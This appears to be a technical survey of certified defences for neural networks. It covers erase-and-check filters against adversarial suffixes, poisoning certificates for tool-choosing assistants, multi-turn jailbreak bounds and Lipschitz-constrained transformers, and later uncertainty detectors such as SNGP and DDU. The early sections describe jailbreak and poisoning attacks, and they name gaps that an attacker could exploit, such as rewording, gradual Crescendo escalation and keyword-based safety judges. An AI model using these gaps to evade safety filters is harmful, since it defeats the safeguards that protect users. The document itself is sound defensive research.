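The erase-and-check method removes the last token of an incoming prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each shortened version, and the system treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. So if the filter flags P by itself, the system also catches P with any suffix of up to d tokens.

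The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter calls for a 100-token prompt, erasing up to 20 | Most tokens erased in tests |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 30 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 | 30 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ | 6 |

With a small trained classifier as the filter, erasing up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens.

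With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method certified 92% of 520 harmful prompts. With the small classifier, it certified all 120 prompts in that classifier's test set. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the two versions correctly passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts. Without the erasing, an attack that appended 12 tokens cut the small classifier's detection rate to zero.

The 92% is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked, so it is the same for every attack length and position. A filter that flagged everything would score 100%. The certificate is useful only if the filter also lets safe prompts through, which Kumar and colleagues show by testing, not by proof. Erasing more tokens makes it harder to let safe prompts through, because fragments of them can look harmful, as "How do I kill a" does when cut from "How do I kill a process in Linux?"

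The guarantee also holds only if the attacker leaves the harmful request intact and the filter detects it. Prompts that reword the request, translate it or spread it over several messages are outside the certified set. The 8% of harmful prompts that the Llama 2 filter missed need no added tokens, and because the attacker chooses P, they can search for more wordings that the filter misses. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the harmful prompt itself as future work.

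### Tampering with the training data

An attacker can also act before a model is deployed, by slipping harmful examples into its training data, which is called poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify generated text and tool calls against poisoning. Their ball contains every dataset that differs from the real one in at most k examples.

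One certification method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the output. Each example belongs to one part, so changing it can change only one vote. A changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k examples cannot alter the result.

This proves that the output stays the same, a property they call stability. They also certify validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, because many changes to a text are harmless. Validity can be much easier to prove than stability. Suppose 20 models cast 10 votes for A, 9 for B and 1 for a harmful output H. Changing one vote can turn the answer from A to B, but making H win takes at least six changes, because the attacker must take votes from both A and B.

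Their main experiment tested an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with about one billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different tool. The assistant chose the right tool 67% of the time, so many of its certified choices may be wrong. Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

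The proof covers only the examples used in this final stage of training. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

Longer outputs are harder to certify because each token depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker choose each token by a vote among several models. In tests with 20 models trained on human preferences, the output was provably stable for about six tokens on average if the attacker changed one example, and for half a token or less if the attacker changed nine. They could rule out a specified harmful reply for 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example, and for 8 or 9 tokens with nine.

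A variant that evaluates many prompts together kept this second figure above 21 tokens, even with nine changed examples, because it counts an attack as successful only if the harmful output persists across the prompts. This criterion fits attackers who want to change a model's behaviour in general, but for some requests a single harmful answer is enough.

Validity certificates require someone to write down the harmful output in advance. This is practical for tool calls, because the list of tools is finite and the certificate can rule out every tool except the chosen one. But nobody can list every dangerous paraphrase in free text. For example, a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach".

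Voting also made attacks less successful in practice. When an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, attacks that succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model worked less than 6% of the time against the group. But Ghitu and Wicker exclude attacks through the prompt, so their certificates do not cover jailbreaks typed by a user.

### Conversations of several turns

A user who fails to get a harmful answer can try again in the next message, building on what the model has already written. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in each turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, the probability that it stays safe throughout is at least about 0.60 over ten turns and 0.36 over twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to slow this decline.

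They represent each state of a conversation as a point in space and group the points into clusters. They then estimate how likely the conversation is to stay safe within each cluster and when moving between each pair of clusters. An algorithm uses these estimates to find the worst path over k turns. They combine this result with an estimate of how often a turn preserves most of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region.

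| Model | Turns | Multiplied bound | Their bound | Conversations that stayed safe under a gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |

The bound is better than plain multiplication but still falls quickly. It also assumes that every message the attacker sends is within five character edits of a reference message, a limit that jailbreakers don't have to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover attacks that work through meaning, such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. They report that the original Crescendo attack has succeeded almost every time in fewer than ten turns, which is incompatible with a 32% chance of staying safe. Their own tests used a weaker version with fixed templates.

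Even within five edits, the numbers are not a proof. The theorems require the lowest probability of safety over every state in a cluster and every allowed message. In the experiments, the researchers estimate this minimum from about 100 sampled perturbations per cluster. A model that refuses 95% of randomly misspelled requests may still comply with one particular misspelling, and an attacker would look for that one. The researchers also built the clusters from 500 safe conversations, and they note that these may not cover the states an attack leads to.

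The result also depends on how replies are judged safe. By default, a program labels a reply safe if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and unsafe if it contains certain keywords without a refusal. A reply that opens with "I cannot recommend this" and then gives full instructions could therefore be labeled safe. With a neural classifier as the judge, the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2-7B was 0.33 instead of 0.36. The difference is small, but neither judge is guaranteed to label replies correctly.

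### What carried over from images

The margin argument works for text because it needs only a limit on how much one unit of change, such as an edited character or an altered training example, can affect the model's output. Smoothing works because random deletion can remove an attacker's word, much as noise can mask a small change to a pixel. Neither argument depends on whether the change preserves meaning. For photographs, researchers could choose a radius small enough that changes within it nearly always did, but for text even a limit of one edit does not ensure this.

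Erase-and-check avoids this problem by certifying only the label "harmful". Adding words seldom makes a harmful request harmless, so that label can remain correct across an enormous set of prompts, most of which look nothing like the original. Similarly, validity certificates can rule out a particular output and let everything else vary. Both approaches are closer than a constant answer to what people want from a language model, and to the broader aim of bounding harmful outputs over all prompts. But they rely on a filter to recognise harm or a list to specify it, and a mistake in either undermines the guarantee even when the proof is correct.

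## Bounding the sensitivity of self-attention

The certificates that take the least compute divide the gap between a model's top two scores by a bound on the model's Lipschitz constant. Today's language models are transformers, and so is the CLIP image encoder that LLaVA uses. A transformer alternates self-attention with small conventional networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Self-attention, unlike an MLP, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so nobody can compute this kind of certificate for a standard transformer without changing the attention or limiting its inputs.

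### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Attention lets each token collect information from the others. Three learned matrices turn token i's vector xᵢ into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values:

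$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, x_j W_V$$

where d is the length of the query vector. In a linear layer the weights stay fixed after training. The attention weights P depend on the input, so changing a token changes both the values in the average and how much each one counts. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this makes the layer's sensitivity unbounded in every ℓp norm.

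The smallest case shows why. Let each token be a single number, set all three matrices to 1, and take the tokens 0, c and −c. The first token's score with every token is zero, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is their average, 0. If the first token rises slightly, its score with c goes up and its score with −c goes down, and the average moves towards c. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

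$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{0^2 + c^2 + (-c)^2}{3} = \frac{2c^2 + 1}{3}$$

The 1/3 is the first token's own share of the average. The other term is the variance of the three tokens, which determines how far the average moves when the weights shift. The derivative is 1 at c = 1, 67 at c = 10 and 6,667 at c = 100. It has no finite bound, because c can be as large as we like. At c = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5.

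Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors of any length and show that adding constant offsets to the queries and keys does not bound the sensitivity. The steepness is hard to separate from attention's purpose, because it lets a small change in a query switch the output from one stored value to a very different one.

### Normalisation and residual connections

In practice, attention does not receive arbitrarily large vectors, because a normalisation layer rescales each token. The usual version, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the token's components and divides by their standard deviation. But the division can amplify small changes in the token, and Brau and colleagues note that this amplification grows without limit as the components approach each other. For example, layer normalisation turns a token with components (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1), and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1,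 1), so a change of 0.002 in each component becomes a change of 2.

Developers usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the amplification is finite but can reach 1,000 in a single layer. A bound that multiplies this factor across 24 such layers reaches 10⁷².

Residual connections loosen the bound further. A transformer adds each block's input to its output, and Luo and colleagues show that the constant of this sum is at most 1 plus the block's constant. Even if every block has a constant of 1, the bound doubles with each connection and reaches about 17 million after 24.

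This problem has a simple repair. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, adopt an earlier proposal to replace the sum with a weighted average. For a network with N connections, each one computes

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x)$$

If the block's constant is at most 1, the average's constant is also at most 1, and adding layers doesn't raise the bound above 1. Otherwise, the bound still compounds with depth.

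### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Because normalisation limits the size of attention's inputs, the layer does have a finite constant on the inputs it can actually receive. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated how large it can be. If there are n tokens and no token's vector is longer than R, then

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

Here ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can lengthen a vector, and ‖A‖ is the same quantity for the query and key matrices combined. If both are 1, there are 100 tokens, and R is 15.5, the bound for one attention layer is about 8,300. That value of R is roughly the average token size that Castin and colleagues measured in BERT, an early language model. A similar bound holds for the masked attention in models that generate text, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier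 tokens.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If most tokens attend mainly to the same one, a change to that token changes nearly all n outputs. When n outputs each move by 1, the total ℓ2 change is √n. Castin and colleagues also proved that some permitted input has a local constant of at least √(n−1)/2 when V is the identity matrix and token sizes and text lengths are typical of BERT and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model). Any bound that covers all permitted inputs must therefore depend on length.

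Castin and colleagues measured the local constant on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly as n^(1/4) on these passages and as √n on inputs built to be difficult. If those rates continued to hold, increasing the length from 100 to 100,000 tokens would make one layer about 6 times as sensitive on ordinary text and about 32 times as sensitive in the worst case. In the trained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the size of the normalised tokens varied with the length of the text.

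A certificate for one input needs a sensitivity bound only for the ball around that input, and this bound can be much smaller than one covering every permitted input. Luo and colleagues describe a recent formula that uses the model's attention weights for a particular input. Part of the formula vanishes when each token attends to only one other, because a slight change in the scores then barely alters the weights. That part is largest when a token divides its attention equally between two others. A certificate would need the worst value of this quantity anywhere in the ball, which cannot be read from the weights at the centre.

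### Changing how tokens score each other

Kim and colleagues proposed a different repair, which gives attention a finite constant for inputs of any size. Their L2 attention scores a pair of tokens by the squared distance between query and key, with a minus sign, so that nearby tokens get the most weight:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_i W_Q - x_j W_K\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)$$

The proof requires queries and keys to share one matrix. With the tokens 0, c and −c and unit weights, each outer token gets a weight proportional to e^(−c²), which shrinks much faster than c² grows. The derivative that reached 6,667 under ordinary attention is about 1.4 at c = 1 and almost exactly 1 at c = 10 and c = 100.

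The bound still grows with the number of tokens N. One distant token has almost no influence, but a crowd of them can matter. N − 1 tokens at distance c have a combined weight of (N − 1)e^(−c²) relative to the first token's own weight of 1, and the two are equal when c² is the natural logarithm of N − 1. The variance that drives the derivative can therefore grow with log N. In the ℓ2 norm, there is an additional factor of √N. The part of Kim and colleagues' bound that depends on length is

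$$\sqrt{N}\,\big(4\varphi^{-1}(N-1) + 1\big), \qquad \varphi(x) = x\,e^{x+1}$$

For the 576 image patches that LLaVA processes, this is about 400 per attention layer. For a text of 100,000 tokens, it is about 10,900.

LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses cosine similarity instead. It scales each query and key to length 1 before taking the dot product, so the scores cannot become large. It also replaces layer normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. But scaling a vector to length 1 has the same weakness as layer normalisation, because a tiny change can reverse the direction of a tiny vector. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer's official code adds no constant to prevent this, which may make a finite bound impossible. When they added 10⁻⁶ and trained a language model with the same design, their bound was about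 10¹²⁹.

### Certified vision transformers

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) used L2 attention to certify vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They started with a trained model, replaced its attention with L2 attention and retrained it. For each layer, they then alternated between shrinking the weights and adjusting them to keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones. A last round of training recovered some of the lost accuracy.

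CertViT reduced the Lipschitz bounds of small transformers, with 1 to 9 million parameters, from between 10¹³ and 10²⁸ to between 1.2 and 13.2. On CIFAR-10, a transformer treated with CertViT had a certified accuracy of 33.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The same method gave 69.1% for a convolutional network with fewer parameters.

Larger models did worse. Of the 14 transformers trained on ImageNet that Gupta and Verma treated, only the two smallest, with about 5 million parameters each, had any certified accuracy (21.7% and 17.3%). The largest standard vision transformer, with 278 million parameters, still had a bound of 1.7 × 10⁹. By the margin formula, certifying one image at that radius would require a gap of about 340 million between its top two scores. Yet the model was 74.8% accurate under a standard attack of the same size. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but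 its distance from the model's certified accuracy of zero suggests that much of the problem is that the bound is loose.

*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) removes attention altogether. Its network, LipShiFT, passes information between patches by shifting some of the numbers that describe each patch to neighbouring positions. Moving numbers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so a shift has a constant of 1. The paper also replaces the normalisation and activation function with versions that are easier to bound, and trains the network to keep its top score well above the others. The results at a radius of 36/255 include those for a convolutional network of the same size (49 million parameters). Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

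| Network | How patches share information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1%, 33.1% | 46.2%, 9.1% | 36.3%, 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 73.6%, 65.2% | 44.5%, 35.8% | 36.2%, 28.1% |
| Best convolutional network | Convolutions | 87.0%, 78.1% | 62.1%, 50.1% | 48.4%, 37.0% |

LipShiFT's computed Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 was 427. A constant this large can still certify predictions, because the certificates depend only on the ratio of the score gap to the constant. Dividing every score by 427 would reduce the constant to 1 and leave the certificates unchanged, so Lipschitz bounds for different networks are hard to compare without knowing the size of their scores.

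The LipShiFT certificates may not be sound. Menon and colleagues multiply the computed sensitivity bound by one minus the dropout rate, the share of units that training randomly switches off. Standard dropout leaves the network unchanged at test time, so the multiplication would lower the bound without making the network less sensitive. In one of their experiments, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this adjustment. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 66.5%, slightly above the certified 65.2%, so the overall figures do not reveal false certificates, but attacks can miss adversarial examples.

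Even if the certificates are sound, they show little about attention. A shift always moves information along the same short paths, whereas attention can connect any two positions, depending on their content. LipNeXt, another certified image classifier, also uses shifts.

Gupta and Verma certified a transformer on some images at a radius that is standard for convolutional networks. The share of images certified was about half what their method achieved with convolutions, and it fell to 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, which is too strong if taken literally. They conclude that Lipschitz transformers are currently better suited to making training stable than to certification.

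### Capping the weights of a language model

Newhouse and colleagues built language models with enforced Lipschitz bounds partly to keep training stable. In large training runs, attention scores can grow until training fails. Developers usually control this with normalisation layers, which are hard to bound. Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalisation and limited the weight matrices instead.

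The method relies on Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that updates a network's weights during training). Each Muon update increases a matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, by at most the learning rate η. Combined with weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a fraction λη at each step, this limit already caps the norm at 1/λ. If the norm reaches 1/λ, weight decay reduces it by η and the update adds back at most η. AdamW, a more common optimiser, does not limit its updates in this way.

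Weight decay shrinks a matrix's effect in every direction, including those where it stretches vectors only a little. Newhouse and colleagues designed an alternative, the spectral soft cap, that mostly reduces the large stretches. It changes each stretch factor x to x − αx³, then applies x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 falls to 0.973, while a factor of 0.1 barely changes. They also tested spectral normalisation, which scales down the whole matrix when its norm is too large. Across 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small language models, weight decay and spectral normalisation both reached lower error at a given Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW.

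They also changed the attention layer. Dividing the scores by d instead of √d gives attention a bound of

$$\max\big(1,\; \|v\| \cdot \max(\|q\|, \|k\|)\big)$$

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the sizes of the largest query, key and value. Size here means root mean square (RMS), a kind of average over a vector's components. If none of the three exceeds 1, neither does the bound.

A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a sensitivity bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its prediction error was lower than a well-known baseline's, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The researchers then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text.

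| Model | Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next token correct | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Capped | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Capped | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Capped | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a cap of 16 needed four times as much training text as the baseline to match its accuracy. Without a cap, the modified architecture failed to train.

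The bound becomes so large because it multiplies together the bounds for 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and the attention bounds grow with depth. With a cap of 16, the two matrices of an MLP can together enlarge a vector by a factor of about 227. The weighted average gives each block a share of 1/24, so the limit on the size of the activations can still grow about tenfold at each MLP. Attention's bound depends on the product of two sizes that both grow with the activations, so a tenfold increase in the activation limit makes the next attention bound a hundred times larger.

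If the top two scores differ by 10, the margin formula turns a bound of 10²⁶⁴ into a certified radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Newhouse and colleagues use a different measure of distance from the formula's ℓ2 norm, but converting between the two changes the radius by at most a few orders of magnitude. The certificate is mathematically valid but covers no input other than the original.

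A bound of 10 gives meaningful radii, but the distance used, the largest RMS change to any one token's vector, is poorly suited to text. The vectors in these models have an RMS size of about 1, so two unrelated tokens are typically about 1.4 apart. If a ball is large enough for an attacker to replace one token with an unrelated one, the attacker can therefore replace every token at once. A model certified at that radius would have to give the same answer to almost any text of the same length. A useful certificate for text would need to be based on a distance that counts changed tokens, as edit distance does.

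The measured activations suggest that the network is far less sensitive than its bound. For the model with a cap of 16, the calculation allows activations above 10²⁰, but the largest on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The largest in the baseline, an ordinary model of similar accuracy, was 148,480, so the caps also kept activations about a thousand times smaller. Most of the 264 orders of magnitude probably come from the method of calculation, since it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible and the real activations were far smaller than that would produce.

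This evidence is indirect, because small activations do not guarantee low sensitivity, and a batch of ordinary text may not contain the inputs on which the network is most sensitive. A more direct test would search for small changes that move the scores as far as possible. Newhouse and colleagues attacked two small image classifiers that had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 but the same ordinary accuracy, about 45%. The classifier with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes. At that scale, the bounds were still small enough to be informative.

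Enforcing a loose bound also limits what a network can learn. To guarantee a bound of 10, Newhouse and colleagues had to cap every matrix at 1, which excludes many networks whose true sensitivity is low but whose layers exceed the cap. The drop in accuracy from 39.4% to 21.2% therefore does not show how much low sensitivity alone reduces accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may require a different architecture or something other than a global Lipschitz bound.

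Limiting weights is practical at much larger scales when the goal is only stable training. Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon that constrains the query and key weight matrices. This keeps attention scores from growing too large during training, but it does not provide a useful bound on how much the finished model's output can change when its input changes.

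## Lipschitz constraints for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a small change to an input can change a network's output. Researchers have paired this upper bound with a lower bound to help networks detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in their training data. Even without an attacker, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a picture of a lorry "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence. If it could detect that the picture was unfamiliar, it could abstain or refer the picture to a person.

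### Distance awareness and feature collapse

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, worked out how a classifier should answer if it knows nothing about the right answers outside its training domain and has to prepare for the worst case. Let q(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to the training domain, and K the number of classes. The best policy is then

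$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

A classifier should rely on its training to the extent that the input is familiar, and otherwise spread its probability evenly over the classes. To do this, it needs a measure of how familiar the input is. Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if its uncertainty rises with the average distance between the input and the training data.

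Ordinary classifiers are not distance aware. Their confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so it can keep growing as the input moves away from that boundary into a region with no training data.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity, so most methods measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes just before its output layer. But ordinary training does not control which features an unfamiliar input gets. A network that separates cats from dogs by the shape of their ears can discard everything else, so a fox may get the same features as a cat. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2020) calls this feature collapse. No method that uses only the features can then tell the fox from the cat.

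An upper bound on sensitivity does not prevent collapse. A function that returns the same value for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, which satisfies any upper bound, and it collapses everything. Preventing collapse also takes a lower bound, which makes the feature extractor h a bi-Lipschitz map:

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad L_1 > 0$$

The upper bound stops a trivial change from moving the features far, and the lower bound keeps different inputs apart.

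### SNGP's hidden layers

Liu and colleagues built a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) around this condition. It changes the hidden layers and the output layer of an ordinary network.

The hidden layers have to be residual blocks, which add a learned function g to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). At each training step, SNGP uses spectral normalisation to hold every weight matrix to a chosen cap. Suppose this keeps the Lipschitz constant of g at or below some α less than 1. Then g can lengthen or shorten the distance between two inputs by at most α times that distance:

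$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound holds because each block adds g(x) to its input x, and g changes too little between any two inputs to cancel the difference between them. If α were 1, g(x) could equal −x and every output would be zero.

The factors multiply from block to block. With α = 0.9 and ten blocks, the distance between two inputs' features is guaranteed only to be between 0.1¹⁰ (10⁻¹⁰) and 1.9¹⁰ (about 613) times the distance between the inputs. One pair of photographs could be six trillion times further apart than another pair and still have the same distance between their features. The network is formally bi-Lipschitz, but the bounds are so loose that they guarantee almost nothing about how well it preserves distances.

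A smaller α gives a useful range. With α = 0.1, ten blocks together multiply distances by between 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can do little more than copy its input. The transformers that Newhouse and colleagues use work similarly. Each block outputs a weighted average of its input and a learned function, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when there are ten blocks. If the learned function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, each block multiplies distances by between 0.8 and 1, and all ten together by between 0.11 and 1.

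In practice, researchers relax the constraint so much that even the weak guarantee no longer holds. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used a cap of 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With that cap, the learned function can cancel its input. The paper also found that SNGP had not constrained batch normalisation, a rescaling step whose Lipschitz constant reached about 12 in trained networks.

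Most networks also map their inputs to fewer dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and the feature list in the 2021 experiments had 640. A continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 must give some different inputs the same features, so no positive lower bound can hold for every possible image. Such a bound might hold for ordinary photographs, which fill only a small part of the space, but unfamiliar inputs may lie outside that part.

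In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended account of SNGP, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) accept that strictly preserving distance is impossible here and probably undesirable. They aim to preserve it approximately and tune the cap on validation data, so the case for SNGP rests on experiments rather than on the theorem.

### SNGP's output layer

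SNGP replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. It compares a new input x with each training example xᵢ through the similarity

$$k(x, x_i) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h(x) - h(x_i)\|^2\big)$$

This similarity is 1 when the features are identical, 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.000004 at distance 5. If x resembles no training example, its class scores approach zero and their variance v(x) approaches its maximum. SNGP divides the scores by √(1 + πv(x)/8) before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and a score gap of 4, raising the variance from 0 to 40 lowers the confidence from 98% to 73%.

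An exact Gaussian process would have to compare every pair of training examples, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates the similarities with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features. But enough examples will fix the weights of all 1,024 functions, and the model's uncertainty then becomes low everywhere, even where there is no training data. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty was suitably high in a gap between the training points after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as low in the gap as on the data. Their method, DUE, summarises the data with a small set of learned reference points instead, and its uncertainty stayed high in the gap.

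### DUQ and DDU

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class c a reference point e_c, called a centroid. It computes a similarity K_c between an input and each centroid and picks the class with the highest similarity. If the input is far from every centroid, DUQ can report that no class fits, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

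To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to its training objective:

$$\lambda\,\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|_2^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

The penalty pushes the gradient of the total similarity towards length 1, so it penalises the network for being too insensitive as well as too sensitive. Penalising only excess sensitivity gave much worse results on a two-dimensional test problem. But the total similarity is a single number, so its gradient points in only one direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, the total similarity could be insensitive to small changes in the other 3,071 directions without increasing the penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

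DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether a special output layer was necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral-normalised residual blocks, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It classes an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these distributions. DDU measures ambiguity separately, from how evenly the classifier spreads its probability across the classes. For example, a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8 is ambiguous but familiar to a digit classifier, and a picture of a shoe is unfamiliar.

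### Benchmark results

The usual test scores a detector by how often it assigns higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar input than to a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested each half of SNGP separately.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ensemble |
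|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| Chatbot requests in scope, out of scope | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DNA from known bacteria, from bacteria discovered later | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. SNGP uses a single network, and it matched or beat the ensemble in all four tests. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks.

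The Lipschitz constraint contributed less than the theory suggests. On photographs, spectral normalisation alone made no difference, and adding it to the Gaussian process changed the score by less than the variation between training runs. It helped more on text and DNA. The DNA task, telling known bacteria from newly discovered ones, is closer to a real use than the tasks with the impressive scores above, but every method did only moderately better than guessing on it.

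Other evidence for the constraint is harder to interpret. In 2021 experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues, one Gaussian-process method scored 0.498 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers without the constraint and 0.959 with it. But the unconstrained version used a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared methods trained on CIFAR-10. DDU scored highest when the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, with 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.937 for DUQ. On CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training data, DDU's score fell to 0.913, just ahead of SNGP but behind the ensemble.

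### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A method that can detect images from another dataset may still fail to detect wrong predictions. Many real inputs are familiar scenes under worse conditions, and the model's uncertainty should show when its predictions on them are likely to be wrong. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested several methods for this on corrupted photographs and on simulated driving scenes with rain and a low sun. They scored each method by how often a randomly chosen wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

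| Test images | Ordinary network | Ensemble | SNGP | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.673 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.788 | 0.635 |
| Simulated driving | 0.854 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.467 |

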